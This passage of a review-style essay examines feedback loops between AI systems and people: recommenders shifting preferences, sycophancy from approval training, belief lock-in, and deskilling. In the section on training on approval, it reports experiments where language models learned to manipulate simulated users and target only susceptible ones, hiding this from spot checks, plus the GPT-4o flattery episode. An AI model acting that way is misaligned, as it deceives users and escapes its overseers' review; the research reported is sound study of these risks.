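| 10 | 1.998 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 57.3 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions approach 2, the solution of θ = 1 + 0.5θ. With ε = 1.1, each prediction is too low, and raising it increases her viewing by even more, so the predictions never converge. In practice, ε would have to fall well before she reached 57 hours a week.

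At the settled point, the model correctly predicts that she will watch two hours of chess. An engineer who checked only its accuracy would find nothing wrong, although she now watches twice as much chess as she would have without the recommender's influence. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a system has left people's behaviour unchanged. To detect the change, the engineer would have to compare her with similar users whom the platform had not steered towards chess.

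People can also respond in the opposite direction. If drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there, ε is negative. With ε = −0.5 in the formula above, the predictions go 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settle at two-thirds. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, expect this kind of response to matter more as AI improves. They argue that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster people, institutions and other algorithms adapt in ways that make those patterns obsolete. Their opening examples are hypothetical. In one, restaurant-booking agents make phantom bookings until restaurants respond by overbooking. But the general point is sound, and it means that premise 1 can be true where premise 2 is false, because people and AI systems may keep adjusting to each other without pushing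 each other further in the same direction.

Repeated retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case in which it ends at the model with the highest error, once people's response to the model is taken into account. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can make retraining settle for a broader class of problems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, also covers a method that seeks stability while protecting underrepresented groups. However, stabilising the model does not necessarily limit how much its users change before it settles.

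The basic theory also leaves out memory, because it assumes that the same model produces the same behaviour no matter when a company uses it. If the recommender went back to predicting zero hours of chess, the user would immediately go back to watching one hour. With a lasting shift in her preferences, she would keep watching chess even under the old recommender, perhaps because she had learned some openings, joined a club and lost interest in the cooking videos she used to watch. The theory shows how influence can grow and settle, but evidence that it lasts has to come from elsewhere.

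### Side effects and incentives

In the chess example, the extra viewing is a side effect. Each model is fitted to past behaviour, and nothing in the training rewards changing that behaviour. A system that could score better by changing people would be more worrying, because further training would make it better at changing them.

A second example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, shows how accuracy alone can create such an incentive. Suppose a user clicks on 70 percent of the sports stories she sees when the system predicts 50 percent, and becomes 2 percentage points more likely to click for every 10 points the prediction rises above that. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75 percent, which matches her click rate. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent. That is too high, since she then clicks only 77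 percent of the time, but the error is slightly smaller because her behaviour has become more predictable. A system that accounted for its own influence would therefore push her further than one that only retrained.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems respond to an incentive to change their users. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The incentive to change users is "hidden" if the training method does not account for the benefit of doing so, for instance because it uses only the immediate result of each recommendation. A different training method can reveal the incentive even if the recommender is scored in the same way.

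To test this, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which showing people a topic increased their interest in it, and in which users visited more or less often depending on how much the top story interested them. They compared an ordinary training method with population-based training, which trains many copies of a recommender at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In 20 runs, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. This is probably because some copies happened to make their users more predictable, scored better as a result, and were therefore copied more. The extra drift occurred only with recommenders that were more than about 60 percent accurate. Some drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how much occurs on real platforms. It does show that engineers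 can increase drift by changing the training method, even if they keep the system's objective the same.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines the growing practice of training recommenders to raise engagement over long periods rather than to get the next click. Companies typically do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If a platform has thousands of football videos and few about pottery, or if football fans watch far more than people with mild interests, turning users into football fans will raise engagement. A standard engagement score would not register any harm even if the system completely replaced a user's preferences.

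In one simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only users' immediate choices did the same to a lesser degree. Removing the long-term incentive therefore reduces this side effect but does not eliminate it.

It is hard to say which shifts are bad, since people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing users' preferences with those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random, and looking more closely at any large difference. By this measure, the recommender trained with reinforcement learning did 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 percent worse than one penalised for shifting preferences. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. A departure from the random baseline is not always bad, however, since a friend who introduces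 someone to pottery also causes one. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences over one with an incentive to keep them fixed, because they think people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

This work showed that the incentive can exist and that systems trained with some methods act on it. Carroll and colleagues reported that, as of 2022, nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice.

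### Training on approval

Chatbot developers use a more direct signal than viewing time. They ask people which of two responses is better, or collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and train a "preference model" to predict these judgements. They then train the chatbot to give responses that the preference model scores highly. People usually approve of good answers, but they also tend to approve of flattery and agreement, so this training can make a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it pleases users at the expense of accuracy.

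In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate these users into giving positive feedback. When only 2 percent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. The models are now old and the users were not real people, so the experiment is evidence of what models can learn when trained on user approval, not of how often chatbots manipulate people.

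A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas so readily that the company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

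The episode is strong evidence for one part of the loop, in which people's approval changes how an AI system behaves. But nobody has shown that the flattery changed what users wanted, or that such a change then influenced a later model. Complaints and OpenAI's reversal also stopped the process quickly, perhaps only because the flattery was so obvious.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

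Subtler effects are hard to find without examining a great many conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind the Anthropic post mentioned earlier. The research covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's product.

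On one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This is close to the account of agency as authorship of one's desires, but it also requires accurate beliefs. Deferring to someone or losing a skill is not disempowerment by itself, so the driver who relies on GPS would not count as disempowered.

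A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used language models to rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It has severe potential to distort value judgements if the user systematically hands moral questions over to Claude, and to distort actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

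| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates also vary widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use. In one common pattern, users asked what to send to a romantic partner, sent Claude's text largely unchanged, and came back for the next message.

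The true rates could be higher or lower. People who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so, and people who still believe something false won't express regret. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably lower bounds. But rating errors could inflate the rates for rare categories. The automated ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95 percent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the software wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent.

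Some conversations contained a small feedback loop that involved no retraining. When beliefs were at stake, the typical user looked for confirmation, received it from Claude, and built a more elaborate belief on it. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations about value judgements or actions mostly stayed level, with users returning for another verdict or another script. Self-reinforcing feedback is therefore more typical when people rely on AI for beliefs than for value judgements or actions.

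Sharma and colleagues tracked the problem over time in a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over this period, most sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common that summer, but declined towards the end of the period. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models cannot be the whole explanation.

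Users turned to Claude more often for the riskiest subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Perhaps people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people had started leaving ratings. Better models could even have produced part of the rise. If they made fewer ordinary mistakes, users would leave fewer ratings about such mistakes, and conversations about personal problems would make up more of the sample. Premise 2 would predict this trend, but so would several more mundane explanations.

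Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of every kind. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted or made judgements against their own values, partly because the signs of this often include regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to correct harms that users notice, but may also reward a chatbot for unnoticed harms.

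Users' apparent liking for disempowering responses could make later models more disempowering, depending on how developers use the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model for Anthropic-style training, which aims to make a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless. They generated 360 prompts that invited disempowering responses and drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting responses by the preference model's scores barely changed the share that were disempowering, so the model neither reinforced users' apparent preference nor counteracted it. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the responses was inconsistent, so this is only tentative evidence that careful training can keep this part of the loop weak.

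There is separate evidence that a chatbot's flattery can change what people do. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a personal conflict after interacting with a sycophantic model. This effect followed brief use, so it does not show that people develop a lasting habit of avoiding reconciliation.

### Experiments on ranked feeds

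Social media offers a better chance to test for lasting effects, because researchers can change some users' feeds and compare those users with others. Some of these experiments measure only what people see. In a Twitter experiment that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, some users had a personalised timeline while others saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár and colleagues found that personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and that mainstream right-wing parties benefited more than left-wing ones. This is good evidence that ranking changes people's exposure to politics, but it doesn't show whether their views changed.

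Guess and colleagues (2023) measured users' views in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. Feed algorithms may have little influence on such attitudes, or three months without them might be too short to undo the effects of years of exposure.

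For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right, for instance on the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the researchers switched the algorithm off.

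The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out this kind of memory, which suggests a different reading of the Facebook result. Finding no effect from removing an algorithm does not prove that introducing it had none. Still, what lasted on X was partly a list of accounts, which users can edit at any time. Neither switch significantly changed people's party identification or their hostility towards the other side. The experiment shows that a feed can leave lasting habits, but it offers weaker evidence that a feed changes what people fundamentally care about.

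A more targeted change to the feed may affect hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show X users more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents. After ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, seeing more of these posts had made users feel about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer had made them feel about two points warmer. The effect is small, and ten days is too short to tell us much about whether it would last.

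These experiments test how a feed changes people, but not how the changed people then alter the feed. A few thousand participants hardly affect the data that a recommender with many millions of users learns from. So the self-reinforcement in premise 2 remains largely unmeasured, though premise 1 has reasonable support for recommenders, because platforms train on behaviour and ranking affects it. The experiments also concentrate on politics, and people's political views may be harder to change than their taste in videos.

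A platform could test the whole loop by dividing its users into separate groups, each with its own recommender. It would retrain some recommenders only on their own group's behaviour and leave the others unchanged. If users' interests drifted further with each round of retraining than under the unchanged recommenders, the platform could use the difference to estimate the loop gain. It could then return everyone to the same feed to measure how much of the change had become a lasting preference.

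## How shared AI advice can narrow what people believe

A recommender adjusts to each user separately, so it can pull people in different directions. Chatbot developers mostly train one model on the combined preferences of all its users, and the model gives many of them similar answers. If those answers influence what people believe, and the next model learns from those beliefs, a whole population could drift towards the same views. For beliefs, premise 2 means that each pass through this loop makes people's views more alike, or makes people more confident in the views they already share.

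### Counting the same belief twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such a loop can end in lock-in, where one belief dominates and new evidence can no longer change it. This happens because users and developers mistake a repeated belief for new evidence. Suppose many people lean slightly towards believing that a new medicine is dangerous. They mention this to a chatbot, its developer trains the next version on their conversations, and the chatbot now leans the same way. Each user treats its answer as an independent opinion and becomes more confident, although the answer partly reflects what users told it. The developer then treats their added confidence as further evidence that the medicine is dangerous.

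In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, which is right on average but noisy, and combines all their measurements so far with what they hear from others. People hear only from the AI and not from each other. The weight that the AI gives to each person's belief is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the AI's answer is λ₂. A weight of 1 means treating a report as no less trustworthy than one's own belief, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting its claimed precision by a factor of ten. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone settles on a false value if

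(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and that everyone approaches the truth if the product is 1 or less.

The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is the loop gain for confidence. If each person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each person then adds λ₂ times that amount to their own. With N = 101 and both weights at 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any weights above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. If both are 0.2, the gain is 4, and the confidence people take from the AI quadruples on every round trip. Real measurements add only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so new ones soon have almost no effect, and any error in the early measurements becomes permanent.

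This low threshold depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to a poll of five million strangers than to a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the gain would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also counts any permanent error as a false belief, including errors too small to do much harm.

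The other crucial assumption is that nobody corrects for the double counting. Users who realised that the chatbot was partly repeating them, or who found mistakes when they checked its answers, would presumably lower λ₂. In the general form of the model, lock-in happens above the threshold even when the AI takes its own measurements. Independent knowledge lowers the gain only if it replaces some of the weight the AI gives to users' beliefs. Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking and independent AI capabilities would interact with the loop.

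Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, include checking in a related model, which tracks errors rather than confidence. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other, and resharing multiplies errors by α. Checking removes a share δ of all errors in each round, while filtering removes a share κ of the AI's errors before anyone sees them. Errors die out if

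(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

Suppose people get 40 percent of their information from AI, resharing magnifies errors by 30 percent, and checking catches a tenth of them. Without filtering, the left side is 1.06 and errors grow. If checking catches a fifth instead, the left side falls to 0.94 and errors die out. Filtering out half of the AI's errors would also make them die out, even if checking still caught only a tenth. In this model, the AI passes errors on without magnifying them, so errors can run away only if resharing magnifies them (α above 1). In that case, getting more information from AI lowers the left side.

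### Simulated believers and real chats

Qiu and colleagues tested whether lock-in also occurs when beliefs are sentences rather than numbers. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model also played an "authority" that got its views from the group. In each round, every simulated person consulted the authority and then updated their opinion. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Opinions started in two camps, averaging about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

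The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as an expert and told it to pick one of the group's existing opinions. They also required the simulated people to take a clear stance and forbade them to call the issue complex. The simulation introduced no new evidence. Because the topics were matters of opinion, it can show that views converge but not that they converge on something false.

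The same researchers looked for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They sorted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were, ranging from 0 if all concepts were identical to 1 if they were unrelated. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

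If new models reinforce what users already think, diversity should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes in the data. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 update, where four of the six measures of diversity showed no statistically significant change. Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest users across updates. All six measures fell after an update, but only two fell by more than chance could easily explain. Both of those drops were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation of the variation that the analysis left unexplained.

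The range of value-laden concepts that users raised grew over the year for GPT-3.5 but shrank for GPT-4. Among light users, those who chatted more raised a wider range, perhaps because they were still discovering what a chatbot could do.

The drops have several other possible explanations. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or a new version may have been better at particular tasks and so attracted more of them. Statistical tests for a sudden bend can also pick up unrelated events around the same time. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur, and they call for randomised experiments. A narrower range of subjects also does not show that beliefs have converged, because two people who both ask a chatbot about abortion may disagree completely.

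### How a small bias grows

Experiments with people give firmer evidence for part of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers gave that answer 65 percent of the time.

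The system magnified the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. When people judge faces inconsistently, the faces are a poor guide to their answers, so the system predicts better by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the system on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", after which it answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were accurate but had the same slight tilt towards "more sad", the system did not magnify the bias.

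Another 50 people then did the task with the biased system. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the system's answer, and could then change their mind. The answers they gave before seeing the system's were "more sad" 50 percent of the time at the start and 61 percent by the last block of trials. The average shift from their baseline was large, at 0.84 standard deviations. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, and they changed their minds in only 11 percent of disagreements, compared with 33 percent for those who worked with the AI. Participants who believed that the AI's answers came from a person also became more biased, but their share of "more sad" answers reached only 55 percent.

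In an experiment with 100 participants, briefly viewing images generated by the AI model Stable Diffusion raised the share who picked a White man as the most likely financial manager from 32 to 38 percent. The share barely changed in a group that saw abstract patterns.

Accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a task where 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects were modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

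These results show that bias passed from people to an AI system and then to other people, and grew along the way. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the system on the judgements it had changed, so they did not test whether a second round would add more bias. The participants ended up at 61 percent, below the system's 65 percent, which is compatible with a loop that levels off. The researchers also did not test how long the effect lasts.

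### Writing and speech

People leave far more data about their language than about their private judgements. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises some earlier experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a chatbot-style model produced essays more like each other's. Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Each writer can therefore have a good reason to use AI even if the group's writing becomes less varied.

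Comparisons between AI text and human text can easily overstate this narrowing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra essay by GPT-4. But few applicants submit untouched AI text, and according to the same paper, most such studies leave out what people write with AI's help. Research cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that students who had previously enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale.

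*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports randomised trials in which AI made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. However, writers may not hold the views in their AI-assisted essays. Someone who accepts a suggested paragraph to save time may have forgotten it by the next day.

Outside experiments, it is hard to separate AI's influence from older trends. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The software's score fell by 10 to 12 points out of 100 over three periods, as traces of the writers' first languages faded. But most of the fall came before chatbots, around when machine translation improved in 2016, and the further fall after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant. The exception was Chinese, which stayed as easy to detect or became easier. The researchers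 suggest that China's separate AI systems may be one reason.

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed AI's verbal habits, since nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in the spoken use of words that AI overuses, compared with a sharp rise in writing. Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so language models may have amplified an existing trend. There is no comparable group of speakers without AI, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the rise.

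### Why old human data is not enough

The lack of a comparison group may become permanent. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish this problem from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose information about what people originally wrote. Developers can reduce model collapse by keeping text written before chatbots, filtering out AI-generated text, and paying people to write new text. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that these measures cannot make the behaviour that produces the data independent of AI again.

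Filtering can identify whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence, but not how a person came to believe it. Suppose a developer wants to know what people think about a new kind of genetic test. An archive from 2020 records opinions that no chatbot had influenced, but nobody in it had heard of the test. The developer could ask a thousand people to write down their views by hand, but many of them might have asked a chatbot about the test the week before. Even those who never use one may have heard its arguments from a friend.

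This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its strength depends on how often people let AI decide for them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" to mean adopting an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking for background information does not count. They acknowledge that existing studies mostly measure willingness or self-reported use and have not shown that delegation is widespread.

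Outside influences have always shaped people's opinions, so the useful baseline for measuring the effect of AI advice is people who haven't received it. Older data can still show how a population has changed, and an experiment can create a temporary comparison group by withholding AI advice on a new subject from some participants. These comparisons will become harder as fewer people form opinions without AI advice.

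### Updating speed and local systems

If developers cannot avoid learning from people whom AI has influenced, they can still choose how quickly to do so and from whom. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study both choices in a model where everyone starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI joins the conversation by collecting beliefs and reporting a combined answer:

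new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A low ρ means fast updating. The group always reaches a consensus, and the question is how close that consensus is to the plain average of everyone's original information.

The consensus can miss that average even without AI. Suppose a majority community is twice as large as a minority one, and two people from the same community are four times as likely to be connected as two people from different ones. The majority holds two-thirds of the information, but its members mostly hear each other, and its views get 75 percent of the weight in the consensus. Now suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to the answer of an AI that draws on both communities in proportion to their size. Under the paper's formula, the majority's weight falls to 72 percent if the AI updates quickly (ρ = 0.1) and to 69 percent, much closer to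 two-thirds, if it updates slowly (ρ = 0.9). The slow AI stays near people's original beliefs for longer, while the fast one soon copies beliefs that the majority's internal conversation has already skewed.

Both versions help in this example, but a real developer would not know exactly how divided the population is or how much each community relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights improves the consensus across many such situations. They prove that such a range exists below a threshold speed but not above it.

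When people rely only lightly on the AI, giving the minority extra weight improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation but worsens it if the communities are well mixed or very divided, so it is not a safe correction. Developers can't use the theorem to find where the threshold lies for any real system. Slower updating would also leave a chatbot out of date in situations such as an epidemic. The model leaves out this drawback because it assumes that no new information arrives after the start.

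Slower retraining does not help in every model. In Bos and Bosi's equations, the speed of retraining affects how fast errors grow or die out, but not which of the two happens.

Whom an AI learns from matters because expertise is often local. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to two topics, such as local hospitals and the local job market, each of which only one community knows first-hand. A separate AI for each topic learns only from the community that knows the topic, and that community relies on the AI more than the other community does. These local AIs improve beliefs on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic. Much of the benefit depends on the assumption that the designer knows who is well informed, which is easier to know for hospitals than for politics.

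A local system in this sense differs from a chatbot that adapts to each user. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation would only replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, though, the small ones are harder to lock in, because with one user and one AI the gain is λ₁λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of them gives the other's belief more weight than its own.

### Agreement and loss of agency

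People can come to agree without losing anything. An accurate algorithm improved participants' estimates in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, and when everyone's estimates get closer to the truth, they also get closer to each other. Almost everyone now believes that the Earth orbits the Sun, and this agreement doesn't reduce anyone's agency.

Agreement is more troubling when it no longer depends on evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people who are locked in keep taking measurements, but the results hardly affect what they believe. They are also mistaken about why they are so confident, which makes the belief less their own. One test would be to tell people how much of the AI's answer came from users like themselves and see whether their confidence drops. A voter who liked a chatbot's arguments about a tax proposal might not care, in which case her agreement isn't troubling. Another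 might become less sure because he realises he mistook the views of people like him for independent confirmation. People probably can't find this out by introspection, given how badly Glickman and Sharot's participants judged what had influenced them.

Questions of value may have no true answer, so for these it matters more whether people encountered other views and could have adopted them. A congregation that agrees on a moral question after a year of debate has exercised collective agency more fully than the townspeople who all brought the same chatbot's ideas to a public meeting.

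Shared advice can also leave a group worse off in some way even when each member gains. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this "algorithmic monoculture", a term from earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Suppose every doctor in a region follows the same diagnostic system, which is right more often than any of them. Each patient has a better chance of a correct diagnosis, but when the system misses a disease, every doctor misses it, so a second opinion doesn't help. The region's doctors have lost collective agency if none of them can notice such a mistake and persuade the others to change what they do.

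## How reliance on AI can reduce skill and shared knowledge

Doctors who all use the same diagnostic system can catch its mistakes only if they can still diagnose patients without it. Such unaided competence is one of the four senses of agency, and it helps protect the others. Premise 2, applied to competence, describes a cycle in which people who get help from AI practise less, lose unaided skill, and so find the help more valuable and rely on it more.

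Suppose a translator starts giving AI ten more documents a month. Her own translating gets slower, so she gives AI another three. If each further increase is also 30% of the one before it, the loop gain is 0.3 and the total increase levels off at about 14 documents a month.

To show such a cycle, researchers would have to test the same people without AI several times and let them choose how much to use it between tests. They could then check whether people who had lost skill went on to use AI more, and whether this led them to lose more skill. A fall in test scores after people use AI is not enough to show this. Researchers would also need a comparison group that does not use AI, because skills change with age and experience anyway. Reliance can also grow for reasons unrelated to skill, such as an employer expecting faster work.

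### Tests of unaided skill

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as a doctor searches the bowel. In a 2025 observational study at several centres, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without this software, during a period when they used it for other colonoscopies. The doctors had become significantly worse at finding polyps by themselves. The study did not assign the software at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline.

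Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether such a loss lasts. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

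| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the software than before using it. However, the trial could have missed a real loss of skill. For the less experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times the odds in the first phase, after adjustment for differences between patients, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The group had also gained well over a year of experience since the first phase, which may have hidden some deskilling.

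Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if deskilling fades once doctors stop using the software. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on it much, because it did not help them find more polyps.

Novices face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, with 585 participants after exclusions, some people solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of these and the other group 77 percent, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but this could have been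 chance.

An earlier experiment by the same team found a larger gap, from 57 to 74 percent, and a significant difference in skipping. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice phase, which weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. The later experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, so its smaller estimate is more trustworthy. Because the session took about 15 minutes and the participants who worked alone had more practice, the gap is better evidence of missed learning than of lost skill.

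How people use the AI seems to matter. In the larger experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the test problems. Those who had mostly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The groups started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

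*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 participants. Those with AI scored 89 percent on a coding assessment, and those without it scored 69 percent. Immediately afterwards, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85 percent of the other group. At a later follow-up, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the other group. These results show that the AI group engaged less with the work, but they don't establish a loss of programming skill, because someone may forget code and still know how to write it.

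In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions from students' ordinary use of ALEKS, an online maths platform, between 2015 and 2025. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, the youngest group.

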